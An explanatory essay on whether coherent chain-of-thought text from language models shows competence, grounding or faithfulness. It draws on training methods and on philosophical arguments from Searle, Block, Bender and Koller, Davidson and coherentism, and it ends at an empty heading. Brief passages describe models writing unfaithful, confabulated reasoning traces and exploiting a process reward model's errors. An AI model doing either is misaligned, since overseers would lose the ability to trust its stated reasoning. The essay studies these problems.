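# Whether Coherent Reasoning by a Language Model Shows Competence or Grounding

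## What coherence, competence and grounding mean

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Before they answer a hard question, they often write out a series of steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a typical response to a question about the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that a perimeter is the sum of all the sides and that one side is missing. It uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169 and takes the square root to find that the missing side is 13 cm. Then it adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm.

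A reader will usually come away from such an answer with three beliefs. The first is that the steps are right. The second is that the model can solve problems of this kind, so it could also handle a triangle with sides of 8 and 15. The third is that the model's answer is connected to the facts, meaning that it has used the numbers in the question and that its talk of triangles is about triangles. The reader infers all three from the coherence of the text, but a text can be coherent when any one of them is false.

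Researchers call the text a model writes between a question and its final answer a *chain of thought*, or a *trace*. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from each other. He calls the science of whether models do this "far from settled". Models do solve hard problems, and two months before the essay appeared, an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. But such successes don't establish what a reader can conclude from how a model's reasoning looks.

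### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the resulting text into a query *q* (the question and any documents that come with it), a reasoning trace *t* and an answer *a*. The model draws *t* from P(*t* | *q*) and then *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *t*).

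The answer thus depends on both the query and the trace. A model can use the steps in its trace as scratch paper. Once it has written "13", it no longer has to find the missing side and the sum at the same time. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass through its network, and that each extra token it writes adds to what it can compute. But a model may also get 30 directly from the query, for example because the 5-12-13 triangle is a stock example in textbooks. The steps may then accompany the answer without producing it, and the text could still be identical to what the model would write if it had used them.

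At first, models wrote chains of thought mainly when users prompted them to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* how Google researchers put worked examples into the prompt, and how a later team got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step". Developers now train language models to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by rewarding correct final answers. A model trained this way is called a *reasoning model*.

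DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 attempts at each training question. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and rewards correct results. Attempts that put the reasoning between the required markers earn a further reward. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the others less likely. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues point out in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) that the reward is spread evenly over all the tokens of an attempt. A mistake partway through an attempt that reaches the correct answer is therefore reinforced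 as much as the step that corrected it.

DeepSeek put no constraint on the content of the reasoning at this stage. The resulting chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company added conversational examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, while the safety reward also covered the reasoning, but only for harmful content. Such training makes a chain of thought read better, but none of these rewards depended on whether each step followed from the last.

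Some developers do reward the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off. A reward for the final answer is reliable when the checker is, but it does not directly show which steps helped. A process reward model, a second model that scores each step, gives finer feedback but can be biased, and the model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents feedback on steps as a supplement to checks on the outcome. DeepSeek itself went further in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), where it rewarded the quality of whole mathematical proofs, using a model it had trained to find faults in them.

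### Coherence, validity and true premises

A simpler problem than the triangle is enough to tell the terms apart. Samineni and colleagues use one in which Erica sees 9 butterflies, a third of them fly away, and the solver must find how many are left. A good trace would be "A third of 9 is 3, and 9 − 3 = 6."

A text has *coherence* if its statements do not contradict one another and appear to follow from one another. A reader can judge this without seeing the question. For example, the trace "There were 12 butterflies. A third of 12 is 4. That leaves 8." is coherent. A logician would also call the argument valid, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But one premise is false, since Erica saw 9 butterflies. In a *valid trace*, every step follows from the actual problem. This requires true premises as well as good inferences, so a reader needs the problem to check it.

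Samineni and colleagues call this kind of mistake a false premise, and they separate it from false rules and slips in calculation. Their example of a false rule involves a survey of 200 students, of whom 80 like basketball, 60 like chess and 40 like both. The trace adds 80 and 60 to get 140 students who like at least one. The sum is correct and the text reads smoothly, but it counts 40 students twice, and the right answer is 100. A slip in calculation would be "a third of 9 is 4, so 5 are left". A trace can also reach the right answer without being coherent or valid, as in "a third of 9 is 4, and 9 − 3 = 6".

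Papers define coherence differently. Samineni and colleagues hold that a valid trace is always coherent, while a coherent one may be invalid. They count a false premise against coherence, so their measure requires the problem as well as the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier would reject the claim that a valid trace is always coherent. For them a step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs, so "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent when no earlier step introduces the 42, even if a reader could deduce it from the question. They also grant that such judgements are partly subjective. Coherence scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

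### Competence and performance

*Competence* is the capacity to do a kind of task correctly across its range of cases, without relying on luck or a shortcut. *Performance* is how well a system does on a given occasion or test. A model that writes the good trace for Erica's butterflies performs well on that problem but may lack competence. The problem may have been in its training data, and the model may have memorized the solution. If so, it may fail when the numbers change to 24 butterflies, of which three-eighths leave.

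The distinction between competence and performance goes back to Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. Since "knowledge" may be the wrong word for a machine, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. A giant lookup table of sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot produce sums outside the table. A network with a general procedure is competent, even if no human adds that way. Mitchell likewise holds that anyone who can reason about addition can do any addition, not just 23 + 37. Researchers therefore care whether a test is *in distribution*, meaning similar to the examples a model was trained on, or *out of distribution*, meaning unlike them, for instance because its problems are longer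 or built differently.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), neither passing nor failing one test proves whether a model has a capacity, because the prompt's format, length limits and output constraints all affect the result. For example, a model may correctly work out that 6 butterflies are left but be marked wrong because the grader required the number in a box.

If competence is judged under "ideal conditions", a defender of a model could blame any failure on the conditions. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a failure can be discounted only if its cause lies in parts of the system that do not contribute to its success. For example, a student who can do a long multiplication on paper but not in her head has not failed at multiplication. The principle seems right, but applying it requires some knowledge of which parts of the model contribute to its success, and a chain of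 thought does not show this directly.

### Three senses of grounding

*Grounding* is a connection between what a model says and what its words are about, and writers use the term for at least three such connections. One is reference, or whether the word "butterfly" in a model's output refers to butterflies. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, which is related to John Searle's Chinese Room argument.

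Grounding can also mean using the evidence supplied. Lee and Hockenmaier count a step as grounded if it is true according to the query. In their example of a failure, a step places the drummer Buddy Rich's birth in Chicago, but the document in the query gives his birthplace as New York. The trace that began with 12 butterflies fails in the same way.

The remaining sense of grounding concerns causes. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, calls an explanation grounded if the mechanism it states matches the observable changes. Suppose Erica asks why the butterflies left, and the model answers that a cold wind drove them off, when a cat had run through the flowerbed. The model has named the wrong cause, even though its words may refer correctly and it may have used the 9 and the third correctly. A trace can also be grounded in the evidence but wrong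 about the garden, as it would be if it started from Erica's count of 9 when there were actually 10 butterflies.

### Faithfulness and basing

Now suppose the prompt contains a note with the number 6 on it. The model takes its answer from the note but writes out the division anyway. The trace is coherent and valid, and it uses Erica's numbers, but it lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which a chain of thought reports what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the answer depend on the steps and that the chain leave out no critical cause, although it need not list every internal operation. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but concede that this is not strictly necessary, since a model can itself reason badly. If a model computes a third of 9 as 4 and so arrives at 5, a trace that shows those steps is faithful but wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that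 many papers use "faithful" differently, for text that agrees with its source and with its own earlier steps.

A *confabulation* is a sincere-sounding explanation that someone makes up after the fact and that does not give the real cause. The term comes from neuropsychology. Chacón Sartori describes patients with certain brain lesions who give plausible but mistaken reasons for their behaviour and believe them.

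Faithfulness is a property of the report, whereas *basing* is a relation between an answer or action and the reasons given for it. The relation holds when those reasons produced the answer or action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it for beliefs, saying that a belief is based on a reason if the person holds the belief for that reason. Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented a difficult case in which a lawyer's client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer reads in the cards that the client is innocent of the eighth, and believes it. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence for the same conclusion and sees that it is correct. But everyone badly wants the killer of all eight victims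 found, and only his faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain his belief. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman thought that a belief based solely on the cards could not be knowledge, however good the lawyer's other argument was.

Most accounts of basing are causal. Kevin McCain proposes, roughly, that a reason causes a belief if changing the reason would change the belief in a regular way. To apply this test to a language model, a researcher can alter the trace *t*, keep the query *q* fixed and see whether P(*a* | *q*, *t*) changes. Philosophers know from other cases that this kind of test can fail when more than one thing is enough to produce the result. A table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle may stay up when someone removes the fifth, although the fifth could have held it up alone. Similarly, a model that can get 6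 from the question may still answer 6 after an edit to the trace, even if the original trace would have been enough. Partly for this reason, researchers also look inside the model, for instance with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity.

### Coherence as evidence

People have good reason to trust a clear explanation from another person, because humans who explain something well can usually also do it well. Examinations rely on this when they require candidates to show their working, since someone who cannot do a problem can rarely write a convincing solution to it without having seen it before. Invigilators and new questions prevent most of the exceptions. But Millière and Rathkopf note that tests of humans rely on background assumptions about how humans operate, and that there is no reason in advance to expect these to hold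 for language models. The relevant assumption here is that coherent working is hard to produce without the skill. A model has learned to produce probable text from an enormous number of worked solutions, so it may produce coherent working more easily than a person would.

Chacón Sartori expresses the suspicion in the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms. An explanation can be "lovely", meaning simple and unifying, or "likely", meaning probably true, and Chacón Sartori argues that training favours the lovely ones. His argument fits training on human text and human preferences better than training on checked answers, where an elegant chain of reasoning gets no reward for its elegance if the result is wrong.

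It helps to treat the matter as one of evidence. How much more likely is a coherent chain if the competence is there than if it is not? Statisticians call the answer a likelihood ratio, and it tells a reader how far to move:

odds of competence afterwards = odds beforehand × P(coherent | competent) / P(coherent | not competent)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that competent students write a coherent solution 90% of the time and incompetent students 10% of the time. A coherent solution is then nine times as likely from a competent student, so an examiner who started at even odds ends up 90% sure that the student is competent. Now suppose that a model writes coherently 98% of the time when it has the competence and 80% of the time when it does not. The ratio is only about 1.2, and the same examiner ends up 55% sure. Coherence is much weaker evidence of competence in the model, even though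 the model writes coherently more often than the students do. Incoherence from the model would be stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely without the competence as with it, and it would lower the examiner's confidence to about 9%.

No single ratio covers all language models or all tasks, and the ratio can differ for valid steps, grounding and faithfulness. Whether several agreeing chains are stronger evidence than one depends on how independent their errors are. The strength of the evidence also depends on the alternative to competence. A detailed chain that fits the problem and ends in the right answer is strong evidence against a lucky guess. Coherence is no evidence against a memorised solution, which reads exactly like one the model worked out. Erica's 9 butterflies do not show which case applies, though 24 butterflies and three-eighths might.

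## Thought experiments about coherent talk without understanding

A memorised solution can be good text produced without the skill usually needed to write it. Philosophers and linguists have imagined much broader cases, in which a system converses coherently about everything but, they argue, still lacks something. John Searle says it lacks understanding, and Ned Block says it lacks intelligence. Stevan Harnad, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller are concerned with grounding in the sense of reference. A system might have one of these without the others, so an argument that it lacks reference may not show that it lacks intelligence.

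### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. Such a program can answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says whether he did. Some researchers held that a computer with the right program would literally understand the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it with a thought experiment.

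Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and the people outside find both sets of answers equally good, even though he understands only the English ones.

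Searle argues that in this scenario he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he does not understand Chinese, so running the program is not enough for understanding. The same would hold for any other program, because a person could follow its rules with as little understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules about shapes) but no semantics (meaning). He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he says that something made of other materials might also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

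The reply Searle heard at Berkeley was that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and since he still understands no Chinese, neither could it. This inference is doubtful, because a part can have abilities that the whole does not have in the same sense. When one computer simulates another, the simulated machine may open files that the host's own software cannot. Searle has a better argument: his opponents credit the system with understanding only because it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. But this argument does not show that the system lacks understanding.

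Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that adding causal relations with the outside world concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also thinks the robot would not help, because he could sit inside it and receive symbols that, unknown to him, came from the camera, and he would understand no more than before. He responds similarly to the idea of simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes. In each case he infers that the whole system does not understand because the man does not, so the earlier doubt about that inference applies here too.

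Searle stipulates that the room can answer any question about a Chinese story as well as a native speaker can, so his argument does not cast doubt on competence. Someone can accept it and still infer from a model's coherent answers that the model can handle more questions of the same kind. The argument counts only against the further inference that the model understands what it writes.

### Block's stored conversations

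A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. This definition descends from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

Block describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in that time. A large team of programmers goes through them all and records every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C.

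Block's machine replies sensibly to everything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because it only looks up its replies. If he is right, the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems like a genius until people discover that he plays well by copying each one's moves against the other.

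One objection is that the table could not exist. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because a definition has to hold in every possible case.

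That is a good defence against a definition, but a reader of a chain of thought wants to know what probably produced the text. A table that cannot exist did not produce it, so an hour of sensible, unrehearsed conversation is excellent evidence that a system has some more efficient way of finding its replies. It is weaker evidence of what that way is. Block suggests that a smaller store of conversations could cover a lot of conversation if programmers added tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. When someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about the person's father. On a narrow subject, such as stock problems from school textbooks, a lookup table is feasible.

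The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to build the practical objection into the definition of intelligence. He would define it as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponentially growing search, where each added step might multiply the work by ten. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because the amended definition refers to what goes on inside the system. He also finds the definition ambiguous, because it could require a system either to avoid exponential growth altogether, which human beings may fail to do, or only to postpone it for long enough, which some version of his machine may manage.

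Block replies similarly to the objection that his machine has nothing to say after its hour is up. He grants that people with unlimited memory and patience could probably go on talking for ever, while his machine could not, but he notes that nobody can spell out this idealisation without describing inner mechanisms. Spelling out competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions also requires describing its inner mechanisms. So Block's argument bears on competence in a way that Searle's does not, by giving a reason to look inside a model even when its answers have been good.

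### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how someone could learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up one unknown symbol would lead only to more unknown symbols. People can decipher ancient scripts because they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad adds that having all of Chinese literature would help no more than having the dictionary.

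Harnad's argument concerns systems that handle symbols only by their shape. In such a system, only other symbols could explain a symbol, and those need explaining in turn. So any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who interpret them, as with the words in a book. Harnad concludes that at least some symbols must connect to the world through something other than symbols, and he proposes the senses. A person who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can recognise a zebra from the description "horse with stripes" without ever having seen one.

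In a note, Harnad limits the symbol grounding problem to attempts to model the mind. If a program does everything its makers want, they have no reason to demand that its symbols have meaning of their own. A program may be competent even if its symbols don't refer to anything, although Harnad suspects that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots.

Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and not with symbols in Harnad's strict sense. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the grounding problem remains, because a vector that summarises how words occur together needs a connection to the world as much as a symbol does. They also do not think that adding sensory data solves the problem by itself. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict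 these recordings. The model would link the word "horse" very closely to images of horses, but it would still be using records of other people's encounters with the world. Linking words to images connects one representation with another, but does not explain how either comes to be about horses.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies the problem directly to language models. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that someone open a particular window. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but not what speakers use them to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that such a model cannot learn the relation, however much text it is trained on.

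Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them, B, replies to the other, A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

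Bender and Koller claimed that the octopus lacks meaning and that its messages would eventually reveal this. Later models have undermined the prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that these models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the octopus. In that version, the messages don't reveal whether the octopus's words refer to anything, so a model's good advice about sticks doesn't refute the claim that the octopus lacks meaning.

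The octopus argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller concede that code collections contain tests which pair a program's inputs with its outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these would have partial grounding. Rewarding a model when its code passes tests, as DeepSeek did, goes beyond form in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in a later blog post that models had also become more multimodal and used tools more often. Many current systems therefore differ somewhat from the octopus, although they still learn mostly from text.

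### Meaning as a place in a network

Another reply to the octopus argument is to deny that meaning requires reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that people understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which has none at all. Even for concrete words, knowing how a concept relates to others matters more than knowing the word's usual referents. Anyone who knows the word "stamp" can accept a postage stamp that is made of glass, is too small to see or consists of an electronic tag inside the envelope, because she knows how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery.

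On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Text can reveal these relations because people with concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements can reveal gravity because gravity produced them. The octopus would then know part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of meaning, important for some words and not for others. They also hold that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to find out what meanings it has, because nobody can tell this from its training data.

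If they are right, coherence matters more than the critics allow, because using a word consistently with related words is part of knowing what it means. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" is meaningless when a language model produces it. That word is among the most favourable cases for the opposing view, since many philosophers identify its meaning with a few rules of inference.

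Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, so something other than coherence has to determine which of them fits our world. Suppose that a text gave only the distances between cities. A map drawn from it could be perfectly consistent and still be a mirror image, with east and west exchanged. A reader could not detect the error from the distances, but could by seeing where the sun rises. The example also suggests that little may be needed beyond the text. Patel and Pavlick, whose experiments Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, and the model could then produce codes for other colours. It had apparently learned much of the structure from text and needed only a few examples to match it to the codes.

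### Reference through other people's words

Many philosophers of language think that people routinely refer to things they have never encountered. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this view to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who held that a word can get its reference from experts or from a chain of earlier uses. For example, someone who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano can ask a question about him. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models may inherit reference from the human community in much the same way.

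Coelho Mollo and Millière think that an internal state must do more than carry information about a thing to refer to it. Smoke carries information about fire, but by itself it does not represent anything and cannot misrepresent. Some nerve cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they do. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. On this view, an internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so.

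A language model's internal states can meet the first condition because its training text came from people who had seen horses and sticks. Whether they meet the second depends on the training. A model that learns only to predict words might keep an internal state merely because that state tracks words. But developers also train models on human feedback, in which people compare answers. If these people prefer true answers, training favours internal states partly because they track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some models trained on text alone can refer. The case is weaker where people reward whatever sounds convincing, because the internal states may then have a different function. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding at issue but holds that the problem is unsolved.

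A model's words can refer to things even when what it says is wrong. If a model writes that Erica saw 12 butterflies when she saw 9, its sentence can be false only if it is about Erica and butterflies. Showing that models' words refer would therefore show that their chains of thought are about something, but the accuracy of each step would still need to be checked.

### Davidson on coherent beliefs

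The philosopher Donald Davidson, by contrast, argued in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) that most beliefs in a coherent set must be true. If a similar argument worked for language models, coherent output would itself be a reason to think that a model is grounded in the world.

Davidson starts with someone interpreting a stranger's language without a dictionary. She can observe which sentences the stranger accepts and in what circumstances. If he accepts a sentence whenever a butterfly flies past, she takes it to mean that there is a butterfly. To do this she must assume that he is usually right about such things, because if he might be wrong about nearly everything, she could not work out what any of his sentences meant. In the simplest cases, Davidson thinks, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Davidson then imagines an interpreter who knows everything about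 the world. This interpreter would also have to find the stranger mostly right, and since the interpreter makes no mistakes, the stranger would in fact be mostly right.

Davidson's argument is about beliefs, or sentences that someone understands and holds true. He did not think that every coherent set of sentences is mostly true, since a fantasy novel can be consistent and still mostly false. This makes the argument hard to apply to a language model, which will write an essay for a proposal and then an equally coherent one against it. An interpreter therefore cannot simply assume that the model holds true what it writes. To say which sentences express beliefs, she would need further evidence, for example that the model relies on the same claim across many tasks.

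Another problem is that a butterfly prompts the stranger's sentence, whereas a model's sentence is usually prompted by other sentences. Davidson similarly objected in *Turing's Test* (1990) that a judge who sees only typed words cannot observe how the machine's words are connected with things. An interpreter who knew everything could perhaps trace a model's words back through its training text to people who had watched butterflies, and might then find most of its everyday claims true. But their truth would depend on those people's accuracy, and a model trained on consistent falsehoods could be just as coherent.

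Even if the argument applied fully to language models, it would give a reader little help with a particular chain of thought. Davidson argued that most of our ordinary beliefs are true, such as that butterflies have wings and that 12 is more than 9, but he allowed that any single belief may be false. A model can be right about all of these ordinary facts and still begin its solution with the wrong number of butterflies.

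### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett set a less demanding standard for saying that a machine has beliefs. Taking the *intentional stance* towards a system means assigning it the beliefs and goals it ought to have, then predicting that it will act rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by studying its circuits. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs in the full sense, and that there is no deeper fact to discover about whether it does.

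Searle thinks this sort of view makes it far too easy to count as having beliefs. He cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who ascribed beliefs to thermostats, and replies that a science of the mind must begin from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. Dennett could answer that the intentional stance adds almost nothing to a simple description of a thermostat but helps a great deal in predicting what a chess computer will do.

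Dennett's approach is useful to readers of model output because it turns an attribution into a prediction. A reader who credits a model with understanding fractions after one good answer should expect it to solve other fraction problems, and if it often fails, the attribution was a poor one. Following Dennett, Chacón Sartori applies words like "grounded" literally to a model's explanations, but gives them conditions that an experiment can check and makes no claim about inner experience. However, successfully predicting a model's answers does not establish that its stated reasons are faithful.

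### Treating the question as partly empirical

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The paper also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that thought experiments alone cannot settle the question, and that researchers should study whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

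Some philosophers doubt that structure is enough for genuine reasoning. According to Chacón Sartori, Sambrotta (2025) argues that language models follow statistical patterns rather than genuine norms of inference, so they can appear to reason without entering the "logical space of reasons", a phrase from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In Sellars's view, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment to justify it and to give it up if it leads to something false. An experiment can test part of this, such as whether a model that withdraws the premise "3 flew away" also withdraws the conclusion "6 are left". It is less clear that any experiment could show whether the model is bound by a norm or only behaves as though it were.

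Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in a model's internal mechanisms and distinguish three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms an internal feature that unites the different ways a thing can appear, such as a name, a description and a picture. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. Researchers have tested this ability with board games. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that replaces a collection of memorised facts, as when a network stops relying on stored sums and computes them. This is close to the difference between Block's table and a system that works out its replies. Beckmann and Queloz find evidence for all three levels but stress that models often run several mechanisms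 in parallel, so a crude shortcut and a general procedure may contribute to the same answer.

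## When agreement is evidence of truth: witnesses and repeated samples

Most readers cannot inspect a model's mechanisms, but they can ask it for more text. If ten chains of thought for the butterfly problem all end in 6, the answer seems more likely to be correct than if only one did, much as an accusation seems more credible when several witnesses make it. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth, and the same conditions apply to repeated samples from a model and to the steps within a single chain.

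### Lewis's witnesses

Their interest in witnesses comes from *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together and not by resting on a secure foundation. The obvious worry is that beliefs can fit together perfectly without having anything to do with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this the isolation objection.

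In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that agreement can still be evidence of truth. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story. But a false witness could tell any of a vast number of stories, so the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree unless the story were true. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

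Suppose, as in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, that a crime has ten suspects and there is a 10% chance that Smith did it, or odds of 1 to 9. A detective asks a witness whether it was Smith. The witness has an 80% chance of saying yes if Smith did it and a 20% chance if he did not, so a yes is four times as likely if Smith is guilty. A yes therefore raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. A yes from a second, independent witness who is equally reliable multiplies the odds by four again.

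Suppose that the second witness copies the first half the time and otherwise answers independently. Once the first has said yes, the second says yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if Smith is guilty, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if he is innocent. The second yes multiplies the odds of guilt by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

| Who says that Smith did it | Factor on the odds | Probability that he did |
|---|---|---|
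| Nobody yet | 1 | 10% |
| One witness | 4 | 31% |
| Two independent witnesses | 4 × 4 = 16 | 64% |
| Two witnesses, the second copying half the time | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 40% |
| Two witnesses, the second always copying | 4 × 1 = 4 | 31% |
| Any number of independent witnesses who say yes half the time, guilty or not | 1 | 10% |

Independent agreement therefore helps only if each witness is at least slightly reliable alone, and copying reduces what it adds.

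Lewis's remark about the number of possible stories matters when the detective asks an open question. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. Each witness is wrong more often than right, but if two of them independently name Smith, the probability that he did it is 80%, because wrong answers are scattered and rarely match. If Smith's photograph has been in the newspaper, and every witness who fails to recognise the culprit names Smith, two accusations raise the probability only from 10% to 24%, because the witnesses share a source of error even though neither has copied the other.

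### BonJour's bolder claim and Huemer's replies

Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, took up Lewis's example in 1985. He held that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single witness deserves any credence. Lewis had denied this, and the last row of the table shows why. If each witness is equally likely to say yes whether Smith is guilty or innocent, each yes multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of them leaves the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer published an argument to this effect in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

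Huemer later decided that the argument proved less than he had thought. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he notes that it assumes a strict kind of independence, in which one report has no bearing on the other once we know whether the claim is true. A coherentist needs only that the second witness is more likely to back up a true report than a false one. Suppose that when Smith is guilty the two witnesses always give the same answer, yes or no with equal probability, and that when he is innocent each answers by tossing a coin. A single yes is then no evidence of guilt. But two yeses have a probability of 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/4 if he is innocent, so they raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 18%.

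However, two noes raise the probability of guilt just as much. Huemer saw that his weaker condition had this kind of consequence, so he redefined a worthless witness as one whose report leaves the probability unchanged *if the other witness does not confirm it*. This makes the coherentist's position consistent, but it seems to give individual reports credibility again. After one report, the probability of guilt is an average of two values: above 10% if the second witness agrees, and exactly 10% if he does not. The average is above 10%, so the first report has already raised the probability. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

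Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, points to another gap in the impossibility proofs: they do not cover witnesses who agree on incidental details. If two people both mention that the thief dropped a red glove, they were probably both there.

### Whether more coherence means more truth

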